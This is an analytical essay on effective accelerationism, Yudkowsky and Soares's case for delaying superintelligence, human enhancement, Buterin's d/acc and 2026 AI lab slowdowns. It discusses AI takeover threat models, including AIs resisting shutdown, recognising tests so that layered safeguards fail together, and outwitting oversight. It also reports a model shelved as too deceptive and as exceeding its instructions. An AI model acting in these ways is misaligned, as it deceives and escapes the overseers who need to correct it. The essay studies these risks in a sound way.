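A preprint that England (2012) posted under the same title gives an example. One laboratory-made RNA molecule copies itself in about an hour and lasts about four years, so copying it must release at least about 7 kilocalories of heat per mole. The chemical reaction that drives the copying releases about 10, which is enough. DNA lasts about 30 million years, so copying it equally fast by the same reaction would have to release at least 16. That is more than the reaction can release, so DNA could not copy itself this way.

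The formula gives the accelerationists some support. Rearranged, it becomes g ≤ d × e^s, where s is the entropy produced, so a replicator that dissipates more has a higher ceiling on its growth rate. But this is only an upper limit, and a replicator can give off a lot of heat and still grow slowly. England estimated in the preprint that a dividing *E. coli* bacterium gives off less than three times the minimum heat, and in the published paper that it gives off about six times the minimum. He admired the bacterium's efficiency, which would be a disadvantage if nature rewarded dissipation for its own sake.

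A bigger gap in the argument is that the Crooks relation compares a process with its own reverse, while the founders need a comparison between different futures. A newspaper would produce far more entropy by burning than by lying on a table, yet it can lie there for a century if nothing lights it. Physics rules out the ash turning back into a newspaper, but whether the newspaper burns at all depends on the energy barrier to lighting it.

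*Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (Perunov, Marsland and England, 2014), which came a year after England's replication paper, does compare different futures. Its example is a particle in the middle of three hollows in a row, with ridges of equal height between them. Left alone, the particle is as likely to hop left as right. Then an outside force makes the left hollow and its ridge rise and fall. At the best moment, the particle is e^s times as likely to hop left as right, where s is the entropy that the left hop releases. If s is 5, it is about 148 times as likely.

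This is the exponential preference the founders have in mind, and it is real, but it holds here because Perunov and colleagues chose two outcomes that match in every other respect, including the chance of hopping back. In their general formula, an outcome is also more likely if it can take more microscopic forms and if it is easy to reach in the time available. The heat released on the way there makes an outcome more likely only if it is reliably high, because large fluctuations cancel the advantage. They write that maximising average dissipation alone is "not predicted to correspond to a likely outcome".

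Baiesi and Maes (2017), in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, also found conditions in which more dissipation made molecular motors, daily biological clocks and the senses' adaptation to a steady signal each work worse. According to *The evolution of complexity and the transition to biochemical life* (2024), the rate of entropy production cannot determine which of several steady states a chemical system is more likely to be in. England was cautious too, writing in a 2015 paper, quoted in a comment on the LessWrong post *the predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, that dissipative adaptation should seem "too simple an idea to be true".

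Even as a minimum on dissipation, the bound is less relevant to real organisms than it appears. A dead bacterium decays into other things, not back into the sugar and oxygen that went into it, and its decay rate has no fixed connection with the energy dissipated in making it. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, applied the formula to the actual death rate of *E. coli*, about 5 in 10,000 per generation, and got a minimum of 7.6 units. A cell dissipates more than that by splitting one molecule of its fuel, ATP, and a real division produces about 330 billion units.

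Kolchinsky also found an inconsistency in the usual reading, which assumes that each replicator copies itself and reverts to its ingredients at steady rates. For a population of n, the minimum entropy per copy then becomes ln(g/d) + ln n. This is about 14 units higher at a population of a million than at a population of one, and it rises without limit as the population grows. No finite amount of entropy per copy would always be enough, so no replicator can both copy itself and revert at steady rates.

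An accelerationist can give up the theorem and still make the more modest claim that life has spread over the Earth, human energy use has grown enormously, and societies that captured more energy have often pushed aside those that captured less. This trend is real but has many exceptions. Most organisms are still microbes, which have thrived for billions of years without forming civilisations.

### From what happens to what ought to happen

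Even if the universe did favour greater dissipation, it would not follow that anyone should help. In the eighteenth century David Hume complained that writers on morality move from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining the step. A reader's comment on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* makes the same complaint through a story about a doctor who spends an appointment explaining the nitrogen cycle to a middle-aged woman and declines to treat her cancer because, he reasons, the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil.

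A defender may say that the doctor has misunderstood, because e/acc aims to expand life, and curing the woman does that. That aim is sensible, but the conclusion then rests on the judgement that life is worth expanding, and thermodynamics only describes how to act on that judgement.

Verdon's best reply appeals to what people already want rather than to the universe's will, so it needs no step from "is" to "ought". He told Hsu "Accelerate or die", meaning that groups that stop advancing lose ground to groups that keep going. On this view, anyone who wants their children, country or ideas to be part of the future has to keep up. The argument has force, since someone who wants her grandchildren to live has good reason to want a society that can grow enough food and deflect an asteroid.

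But the reply supports a weaker conclusion than Verdon needs. A society needs enough technology to survive its dangers and its rivals, which may be much less than the maximum. The reply also works only if what survives is what you cared about. Somebody who speeds up AI for the sake of her family gains nothing if the AI survives and the family does not. Values can also spread without being good. A sect that forbade contraception and schooling, for example, might outgrow its neighbours for centuries.

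Verdon also argues against utilitarians who want to maximise pleasure and minimise suffering. He thinks pleasure and pain are only the brain's noisy estimates of how likely we are to persist, so it would be better to aim at persistence directly and measure it in physical units. He may be right about how pain evolved. But if pain matters only as a warning about survival, a doctor has no reason to treat a woman's chronic pain when it will not shorten her life or stop her working, and almost nobody believes that.

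He compares critics who find this too cold to people who scolded Galileo for denying that the Earth was at the centre of the universe. But Galileo was making a factual claim about where the planets are. Scientists can precisely measure how much energy a civilisation captures, but measurement can't show that this is the quantity worth maximising.

Verdon holds that every system tries to persist and that greater intelligence helps it do so. People who fear AI believe something similar, that an advanced system will seek resources and resist being switched off. Verdon replies that today's models start up, do some work and shut down, and have little interest in persisting, but he concedes that this could change. If his general principle is right, it probably will, and the principle then supports the fear he wants to dispel.

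In 2022 the founders also wrote that nobody need worry about intelligent machines without consciousness, because these "zombies" would lose out to conscious rivals. They gave no evidence that consciousness brings a competitive advantage, and a machine can already beat every human chess player, though no one has shown that it feels anything. If the founders are wrong, evolution could fill the galaxy with machines and leave no conscious beings.

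### Fisher's theorem

The case for free markets rests partly on a result in genetics that the British statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930 and called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. As the founders state it, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, a measure of how much its members differ. They conclude that a society should let its companies, laws and technologies vary.

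Suppose a population has two equal groups whose children resemble their parents. Members of the first group leave 1.0 offspring each on average, and members of the second leave 1.2. The mean fitness, or number of offspring, is 1.1, and since both groups are 0.1 away from it, the variance is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. After one generation the faster group has grown from 50% of the population to 54.5%, and the mean fitness has risen to about 1.109. This rise of 0.009 equals the variance divided by the mean, 0.01/1.1. If everyone had left 1.1 offspring, the variance would have been zero, and neither the groups' shares nor the mean would have changed.

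The founders are right that selection needs variety, but selection also uses variety up. As the faster group takes over, the mean approaches 1.2 and stops improving until something new appears.

But fitness in this theorem means the number of offspring, not how well anyone lives. Suppose members of the slower group rate their lives at 8 out of 10 and members of the faster group at 5. The average rating falls from 6.5 to 6.36 in one generation and keeps falling towards 5, while average fitness keeps rising. If the slower group were people and the faster group self-copying machines, humanity's share of the population would fall from half to 45.5% in one generation.

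Companies do not have offspring, so applying the theorem to a market requires a substitute, such as growth in profits. Selection among companies then tends to raise profitability. Profit is a decent guide to welfare when customers know what they are buying and the company bears its own costs, but a poor one when a company can drain an oil field quickly and leave the pollution to the neighbours. The case for markets has to rest on economics rather than on the theorem, and economists know well the conditions under which that case holds.

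### Variance and the worst outcome

Hsu proposed a good compromise to Verdon on behalf of the people they both call doomers. The doomers would accept as much variance in outcomes as possible, provided the chance of things going very badly for humans stayed low. Verdon answered that "you can't make that trade" because great inventions are rare and unpredictable. He said a society that cuts off extreme outcomes loses the good ones along with the bad, and ends up rigid in a changing world.

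Verdon's favourite comparison counts against his argument. He praises San Francisco's start-up investors for backing many risky companies and living off the few huge successes. They can back so many because each investor can lose only the money she put in. If one failed start-up in a thousand also bankrupted every other company in the city, nobody would fund start-ups this way.

Evolution has a similar protection, because a harmful mutation usually dies with the organism that carries it. The argument from variance is therefore strong for most uses of AI. A hospital can try a diagnostic program and drop it if it fails, and other hospitals learn from the mistake. But the argument fails for any experiment that could kill people who took no part in it, and we can't use it to identify which AI experiments carry that risk.

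### The argument against central control

The strongest argument in the accelerationist case is partly about knowledge and has little to do with thermodynamics. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, and that prices let them use it without anyone collecting it. The founders of e/acc add that planners use crude models, that information degrades as it moves up a hierarchy, and that even total surveillance would not help, because officials can only act on models simple enough for a person to understand.

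The other part concerns power. If most of the world stops developing advanced AI and Singapore carries on, Singapore wins, so a ban has to cover everyone. Hsu and Verdon conclude that enforcing it would take a world government with control over every chip, and that such a government would attract the people who should never run it. Verdon adds that anyone who corrupts a single centre of power controls the whole system. With the best AI, the government could also learn to manufacture its subjects' consent, and they might never get rid of it.

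This worry is serious, because governments have abused smaller powers, and the people who most want to restrict AI do not always say who would oversee the people enforcing the restrictions. But the argument about knowledge is weaker against a safety rule than against a planned economy. Hayek himself thought that a ban on certain poisons was compatible with a competitive market, because the state need not know what each factory should produce. An inspector who checks that a company has tested its largest model also need not know what customers will do with it.

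Verdon has moved some way towards this. In 2022 he was, as he puts it, for pure decentralisation, but he now thinks a balance is important. He reasons that because little information reaches the top, only simple instructions should come back down, as when the American central bank makes one choice for a whole economy. He still prefers no AI regulation for now and thinks no current proposal has the right scope. However, a short list of tests for the most powerful models would seem to meet his own standard.

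The argument about power is harder to answer. Governments do have arrangements that fall well short of a world state, such as letting inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit factories in their countries. Companies now train the most powerful AI in huge data centres, which are easier to find than a workshop making nerve gas. But countries gave up little of value when they gave up chemical weapons. Verdon makes the same point about nuclear weapons, which he calls purely destructive, and he expects China and the United States to cheat on any pause because AI offers them so much. If his company makes AI ten thousand times more efficient, dangerous systems may also no longer need a large data centre, which would make inspection much harder.

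### Would many AIs be safer than one?

Verdon thinks the greatest danger is a large gap between the most capable AI and everyone else's, because an organisation that could predict its rivals and the public in detail could control them. He therefore wants powerful AI spread among many owners, with open-source models and everyone owning their own computer. He calls for a "Second Amendment" for AI computing, modelled on the American right to bear arms. He thinks defenders should counter an attacker's AI with a better one.

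He gave a new example in July 2026. He said Anthropic had just lost control of who could use its most capable model in a dispute with the US government, and that the dispute would not have mattered if other companies' models had been equally good. A network of rival systems also has no single point of failure, and each owner has a motive to expose faults in the others' systems.

This is a good argument against dictatorship. It does much less against two other dangers.

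One risk is accident or misuse. Suppose that an AI can help design a pandemic virus, and that each organisation holding it has an independent 1% chance per year of letting that happen. The yearly risk is then almost 10% with ten holders and 63% with a hundred. These numbers are invented, and good defences would lower them. But defenders must stop every attempt, and vaccines take longer to distribute than viruses take to spread. Vitalik Buterin's variant of the movement, d/acc, tries to address this by speeding up defensive technologies first.

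The other is that the AIs themselves have aims people would not endorse. Competition protects bystanders only if some competitor is on their side. In the 1880s the rival European powers met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming Africa, and their rivalry did not protect Africans. Rival AIs built by similar methods may also share the same faults, in which case having many of them would protect people little more than having one.

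Whether to spread AI widely depends mostly on which danger one thinks is greater. People who most fear a tyrant with a single powerful AI should want many owners, while those who most fear engineered diseases or misaligned AIs should want few owners, with strong checks on them. Verdon's argument is much stronger if alignment turns out to be easy.

### Where the two movements agree and differ

Effective accelerationism and extropianism both oppose officials who count only the risks of a new technology, but they disagree about what the technology is for.

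| | Extropianism | Effective accelerationism | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose good counts | Individual people, who decide for themselves how to change | Life and intelligence as a whole, in any material; Andreessen puts people first | Mostly differ |
| The role of the body | A starting point that its owner may improve or gradually replace | One possible home for intelligence, with no special claim | Neither treats it as sacred |
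| Caution | Weigh harms against forgone benefits, and restrict in proportion | Keep variety high; the main danger is control | Both count the cost of delay, but only extropians have a procedure for restricting |
| The state | Distrust central agencies; rely on liability, contracts and insurance | Distrust central agencies; no AI regulation for now, perhaps a few simple rules later | Largely agree |

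## The case for delaying superintelligence and enhancing humans first

Some of the people most opposed to building AI quickly share Max More's hopes for much longer lives, better minds and eventually posthumans, but they expect superintelligence to kill everyone first. They would halt AI development, spend the time making people more intelligent, and let those people decide whether to build superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best known of them, originally favored building AI quickly.

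### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky joined the extropian mailing list as a teenager. In his 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity" he wrote that humanity's one responsibility was to produce something smarter than itself, which could then deal with every remaining problem. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to build such an intelligence. In a series of posts in 2008, he explained that this had not frightened him because he had assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and therefore do it.

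In the early 2000s, Yudkowsky decided he had been wrong to assume that a superintelligence would act morally because it understood morality. A good poker player knows how badly her opponent wants the pot and feels no urge to let him have it. A superintelligence might likewise understand human morality better than any person does and have no motive to act on it. Yudkowsky still believed that intelligence was enormously powerful, so his greatest fear became the machine he had hoped to see built.

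For much of the next two decades, Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on what he called Friendly AI, or how to give a machine good aims that would stay good as it improved itself. Mindplex reports that he now considers the project a failure, because companies build AI systems whose inner workings nobody can inspect. In March 2023, just after the open letter asking for a six-month pause, he wrote in Time that six months was far too little. He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium, which governments would enforce by air strikes on illegal data centres if nothing else worked.

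He was very sure both times, which is some reason to doubt his certainty now. But he changed sides because he found a specific error in his reasoning, and few people now defend his earlier view.

### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky set out his case for the general public in September 2025 in a book with Nate Soares, the president of the institute, which by then had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

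1. Intelligence is the ability to predict events and steer them. Human brains are nowhere near the limit, and a machine can run faster than a brain and in thousands of copies.
2. Engineers grow modern AI instead of designing it. They adjust billions of numbers until the system's output scores well, and nobody can read the system's aims off the numbers.
3. Training a system to succeed at long, difficult tasks gives it something like wants, because those tasks reward whatever keeps working towards a goal when obstacles appear.
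4. The wants will differ from the ones its makers intended. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, and the result was a species that likes sweetness enough to invent sucralose and likes sex enough to invent contraception.
5. Most possible wants leave no room for people. Human bodies and farmland are made of useful matter, and people might try to switch the system off or build a rival to it.
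6. A superintelligence that acted against humanity would win.
7. Nobody could learn from the failure. Developers can practise only on AI too weak to take over, and their methods would have to work the first time on AI that was strong enough.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die.

Critics often ask how exactly a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) argues that no one can answer this, because a route to extinction that a person can describe in detail did not take superhuman intelligence to find. He also recalls Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, but was certain that the atomic bomb would never go off. So the lack of a known route isn't much comfort.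 It isn't evidence of danger either, and a sceptic may fairly say that the same reasoning would support fear of almost anything.

The weakest step is the claim that developers get only one try. Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine Asterisk, complained in her review that the argument depends on a sudden jump in AI ability, which the book barely defends. The philosopher William MacAskill raised a similar objection, adding that developers choose what an AI learns from and can test it as they go, whereas evolution had no such control over us. If AI improves gradually, developers have a chance to find and fix faults in each generation before building the next.

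Yudkowsky and Soares answer that however gradual the approach, there must still be a first system that could take over if it tried. They are right, but they have not shown that lessons from earlier systems would fail at that point. Engineers regularly build bridges longer than any before, and the bridges stand because the lessons of shorter ones carry over. But an AI, unlike a bridge, might behave better when it can tell that someone is testing it. How far the lessons carry over therefore depends largely on whether people learn to identify an AI's aims as well as observe its behavior.

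Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, has argued that even a badly aligned superintelligence might spare humanity if it cared about people a little. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI would give up very little by leaving it alone. Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that the same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune is about 77 dollars, and Arnault won't send you that just because he wouldn't notice it was missing. The comparison shows that the sacrifice being small isn't enough to save anybody, but not that an AI trained on billions of pages of human writing would have no concern for people at all.

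On the website of her Human+ AI Project, Natasha Vita-More objects to metaphors such as the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. She thinks it assumes rigid goals and ignores the feedback and oversight that shape real systems. But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only that an AI's goals differ from ours, and they argue that oversight stops working once a system is much cleverer than its overseers. Her stronger objection is that they treat a possibility as inevitable. Without their claim that we get only one try, their argument supports a serious risk of extinction, and the word "everyone" in the title goes further than the evidence, though someone who put the risk at one in five could still want to stop.

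### Raising human intelligence first

Yudkowsky and Soares want to delay superintelligence, not give it up forever. They doubt that people today can solve alignment on the first try, and they think smarter people would have a better chance. An enhanced person would still have human drives and a human childhood, so making one involves far less guesswork about motives than making a new kind of mind.

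Embryo selection is the enhancement method closest to existing practice. A laboratory reads the genes of several embryos from a couple's fertility treatment, and the couple picks the one with the highest predicted intelligence. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated how much this could raise IQ if the genetic predictions were as good as possible. Predicted IQ would vary among embryos from the same parents with a standard deviation of about 7.5 points. The best of ten embryos would on average be 1.54 standard deviations, or about 11.5 points, above the family average. The best of a hundred would be 18.8 points above it, so ninety more embryos would add only about seven points.

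Real predictions are much less accurate. If the predicted score correlated at 0.3 with the perfect one, the gain from selecting among ten embryos would fall to 0.3 × 11.5, or about 3.5 points. That would not produce a generation able to solve problems that today's best researchers can't.

Supporters therefore put more hope in methods that could go further:

| Method | How it works | Possible gain | Main obstacle |
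|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting one embryo in ten | Choose the embryo with the best genetic score | Up to 11.5 IQ points; a few points with weak predictions | Too small a gain |
| Repeated selection | Turn cells from the best embryo into eggs and sperm, make new embryos and select again | At most about 65 points after five rounds, by Shulman and Bostrom's estimate | Making safe human eggs and sperm from stem cells |
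| Editing embryos | Change many genetic variants at once | Supporters hope for tens of points | Unintended changes, and uncertainty about which variants matter |
| Editing adults | Send gene editors into the brain cells of a living person | Unknown | Reaching enough cells, and genes that may act only while the brain is growing |

A gain of 65 IQ points would take an average child to a score that fewer than one person in 100,000 now reaches. Nobody knows whether such a person would be any better at alignment research. IQ tests use problems with known answers, and alignment is difficult partly because researchers do not agree on what would count as an answer.

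Enhancement also has dangers. Nielsen argues that the danger lies in how much power a technology confers, whoever uses it. Enhancement might help people defend against a hostile AI but also create new opportunities for misuse. Yudkowsky himself has a half-joking "Moore's Law of Mad Science", according to which the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. If the threshold is now 160, about 250,000 people exceed it. In fifteen years it would fall to 150, which about 3.4 million people exceed. Raising everyone's IQ by ten points would have the same effect. Yudkowsky can answer that his plan needs a few hundred exceptional researchers, not a cleverer population, but they could also find a faster way to build superintelligence. The plan works only if the halt continues until they have finished.

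A halt would have to last a long time. Suppose a clinic could produce highly enhanced embryos in 2030. The first children would be born in 2031, and few would do original research before the early 2050s. Better laboratories could shorten the biological work but not childhood. This is why the proposal to edit adults' genes attracts supporters despite being the least proven. In a 2023 LessWrong post, "Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible", the pseudonymous writers GeneSmith and kman argued that it deserved a serious research programme. If it worked, the halt might need to last only as long as the medical trials.

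### What a halt would involve

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest starting with a rule that anyone with more than about eight of the most advanced computer chips of 2024, as many as fit in one high-end server, must keep them where international inspectors can monitor them. They set the limit that low because nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous system needs.

Only a few companies can make the best chips, which helps the inspectors, but researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. If the computing power needed halved every year, it would fall about a millionfold over a twenty-year halt, and a model that needs a hundred thousand chips today would need less than one. So a halt long enough for enhanced children to grow up must stop much of the research as well as count chips. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and would make it illegal to publish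 work on more powerful or efficient AI methods.

The charge that a ban needs authoritarian government is strongest when the ban covers research. Inspecting data centres is like inspecting nuclear plants, which many democracies allow, but policing what mathematicians work out on their own computers is not. The one partial precedent is American law, which has treated nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment anyone thinks of them, and the United States has remained a democracy. But far fewer people study bomb design than machine learning, and bomb designs have few civilian uses.

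A halt also has to bind countries that would rather continue. In November 2025 researchers at Yudkowsky's institute published a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits training runs, tracks chips and forbids dangerous research. They admitted that the political will for it did not yet exist. Yudkowsky thinks the two powers should be ready to bomb data centres in countries that refuse to comply. He said in January 2026 that he would call the policy a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war. The threat might deter a small country, but it would be reckless against a country with nuclear weapons, so every nuclear-armed country would have to join willingly.

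### The debate of 9 January 2026

Yudkowsky defended this position in his unmoderated online debate with More, Sandberg and Vita-More. In her invitation, Vita-More wrote that Yudkowsky wanted a global halt and that More defended his proactionary principle. She wrote that Sandberg, who has spent much of his career studying catastrophic risks, brought analytical caution and long-term risk modelling. She herself proposed what she calls cognitive co-evolution, in which people learn to judge, adopt and adapt to AI as it improves.

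They agreed on more than their slogans suggest. Sandberg and Yudkowsky compared memories of who had thought of the paperclip example first, and none of the participants argued that AI was safe by default, but they disagreed about how much safety is enough.

Yudkowsky's opponents favoured what safety engineers call the Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard has holes, like a slice of cheese, and a disaster happens only when the holes in every slice line up. If four safeguards each miss one dangerous event in ten, and their failures are independent, only one event in ten thousand gets past all four. On this view, no safeguard needs to be perfect, and Yudkowsky asks for a perfection that no technology has ever had.

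The calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If one dangerous event in twenty defeats all four at once, for example because the AI recognises every test, the combined failure rate is at least one in twenty, and adding more safeguards of the same kind will not bring it below that. A clever opponent looks for these shared weaknesses, so layered safety works better against accidents than against deliberate attacks. The calculation is reasonable for present AI but doubtful for a system that can plan around its safeguards.

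The charge of perfectionism is also a little unfair. In his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a method of building powerful AI for one crucial task even if it had nearly a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He says no existing method meets even this very low standard.

Mindplex's reporter, who sides with the transhumanists, also replied to Yudkowsky that all complex systems are black boxes to some extent. He wrote that this includes other people, and that we live with them anyway. Similarly, Vita-More told the others during the debate that they were all good people who had known each other for decades and still were not aligned. Both observations are true, but they describe people who are about equally powerful and who usually can't take over the world when they disagree.

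In the discussion of rogue states and other bad actors, the proposed alternative to total control was a "technological immune system", with vaccines against engineered diseases and "lawyer bots" to protect people from harmful AI. Vitalik Buterin had already built a programme around the same idea.

### Buterin's d/acc

Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, published "My techno-optimism" in November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He shares Andreessen's view that technology has done far more good than harm, but he thinks its direction matters as well as its speed. In "d/acc" the letter d can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He would speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, and he names four areas:

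- defence against large physical attacks, including resilient local supplies of energy and food
- defence against disease, through cleaner indoor air, early detection of new viruses in sewage and vaccines that factories can produce quickly
- defence against hacking, through more secure chips, software with mathematical proofs that it works as intended, and cryptography that lets people prove a fact without revealing their private data
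- defence against deception, through tools such as the notes that users of X add to misleading posts

The order in which technologies are developed matters. Nielsen gives the example of a missile shield, which does much more for stability if a country builds it before its rivals have many missiles than if it builds it afterwards. Likewise, a virus that would kill millions in a city with stale air and no vaccine may do little harm in a city that prepared.

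Buterin offers accelerationists growth without a world government, since most d/acc technologies need no one's permission and tend to weaken central power. He also concedes to people who fear AI that it differs from earlier inventions and could end humanity. In January 2025 he added two measures in case defence was not enough. The first was liability for those who use, deploy or develop AI. The second, if liability failed, was a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI machines would contain a chip that needed fresh approval every week from three international bodies. The approval would work for all machines or none, so no official could use it to punish a single rival.

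This partly answers the charge of authoritarianism, because an all-or-nothing switch is hard to abuse selectively. But three bodies that could switch off most of the world's AI would still be very powerful, and the plan requires governments to put the chips into the hardware before the emergency.

An accelerationist can object that somebody has to decide which technologies count as defensive. Buterin answers that he mostly wants to move money and talent toward defensive technologies, not forbid the rest. Telling them apart is still a problem, because laboratories often need to study a dangerous virus to make a vaccine against it. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that one can never "separate the lions from the lambs".

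Nielsen's essay also raises a more serious problem for d/acc, though he does not direct it at Buterin. He calls a cheap, easy method that would let a small group do catastrophic damage a "recipe for ruin". A prepared society can stop some of these recipes, but others may succeed whatever defences people build. Nielsen thinks an easily made self-replicating machine might be one of them. The only protection against such recipes is to avoid the research that leads to them. Yudkowsky would put superintelligence itself in this class, since defences such as better air filters do not help against an opponent that can outthink the people who install them.

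d/acc is most useful against people who misuse AI, and it is worth doing even if Yudkowsky is wrong. Against misaligned superintelligence it mainly provides time, and a pause of a year or two would be too short for any enhanced embryo to reach school age.

### The laboratories slow down

In 2026 some of the companies building AI began asking for limits on how fast it develops. That July, 1,386 employees of companies with the most advanced models signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They wrote that each company and country faces competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

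Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, followed in September. He wants AI for reasons close to More's. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. But Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow down so that work on the risks could keep up.

Later that month OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond what it was asked to do without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Both sides of the argument about alignment can cite this case. Training had produced conduct that OpenAI did not want, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, and OpenAI's tests caught it before release,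 as their critics would expect. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave the company credit but objected that a private business should not make that decision. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. He said the company needed the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that he would delay it further if necessary. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones.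 Amodei wants a law requiring all companies to wait 60 to 90 days, so that AI systems do not design their successors faster than people can follow.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effects for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. His median estimate was that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thought this slightly too low. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate how long the waiting periods would delay superintelligence.

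| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities 2–3 days later | – |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later; of nearly all office work about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months later; about 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

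The effects are small because the rest of the research goes on. A company that delays one training run can use its staff and computers for other experiments, and a company that is not yet allowed to use its newest model can use the previous one, which is only slightly worse. These estimates come from one group's model, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. They would have to be too low by a factor of dozens for the 60-day wait to give embryos time to become researchers.

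Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After Amodei's second essay, he wrote that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50 and that the driver should stop.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks careful developers can make the risks very small. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts the point about careful developers without really arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but not that they will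 do so for superintelligence. This is the same dispute about the single try, and Anthropic's strategy now depends on it.

It is also unclear what one company can achieve by stopping. StanislavKrym (2026) posted Amodei's announcement on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and one reader wondered whether the delay was an ordinary gap between training runs. Another defended Anthropic with rough numbers, arguing that if things go well 80% of the time when Anthropic is in the race and 60% when only its rivals are, then stopping alone makes the world less safe.

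That reasoning does not apply to a halt that everyone joins. With the same numbers, a joint halt would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a good outcome above 80%, ignoring any harm from the delay. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development, as slowly as possible, only if China was determined to race. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so the United States could not wait for enhanced children to grow up without China's agreement. When Amodei wrote his essay, the two governments had gone no further than setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

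## The objection that human limits are worth keeping

Yudkowsky wants to delay superintelligence, but he agrees with Max More that safe enhancement would be good. Other critics would object to radical enhancement even if it had no side effects and nobody ever built a dangerous AI, because they think some human limits are worth having.

### More's complaint to nature

Max More wrote a short open letter in August 1999 and read it aloud at an extropian conference in Berkeley. More (2009), in *A Letter to Mother Nature*, thanks nature for language, foresight and empathy, and then tells her she has "in many ways done a poor job". He announces seven amendments to the human constitution:

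1. End ageing, so that each person decides how long to live.
2. Widen the senses and invent new ones.
3. Improve memory and intelligence.
4. Add a "metabrain", a network of sensors and processors that would make people more aware of themselves and help them regulate their emotions.
5. Take control of the genes, repair the defects that evolution left, and let people choose the form of their bodies.
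6. Reshape motives and emotions, cautiously, in ways that each person considers healthy.
7. Stop relying on biology alone, and build technology into the body.

When More reposted the letter in 2009, a reader asked what status ordinary humans would have in a society where others had adopted the amendments. Francis Fukuyama had already based his case against transhumanism on that question.

### Equal rights and a shared nature

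Fukuyama (2004), in *Transhumanism*, starts from the American Declaration of Independence's claim that all men are created equal, which in 1776 excluded women and black people. Societies slowly learned that being human is enough to give someone equal rights, and Fukuyama thinks they could learn this only because they believed in a human essence that matters more than differences in colour, beauty or intelligence. Transhumanists want to change that essence, so he asks what rights enhanced people would claim over everyone else. He does not object to medicine, and in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) he wanted to steer technology towards therapy and away from redesigning the species.

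In *Transhumanism*, Bostrom (2004) replies that the argument depends on three assumptions: that there is a single human essence, that only beings who have it deserve equal rights, and that enhancement would remove it. He doubts the first. He rejects the second because a conscious alien with a moral sense would deserve rights. If "essence" means the capacity to act morally, the third assumption fails, because a better memory doesn't take that capacity away.

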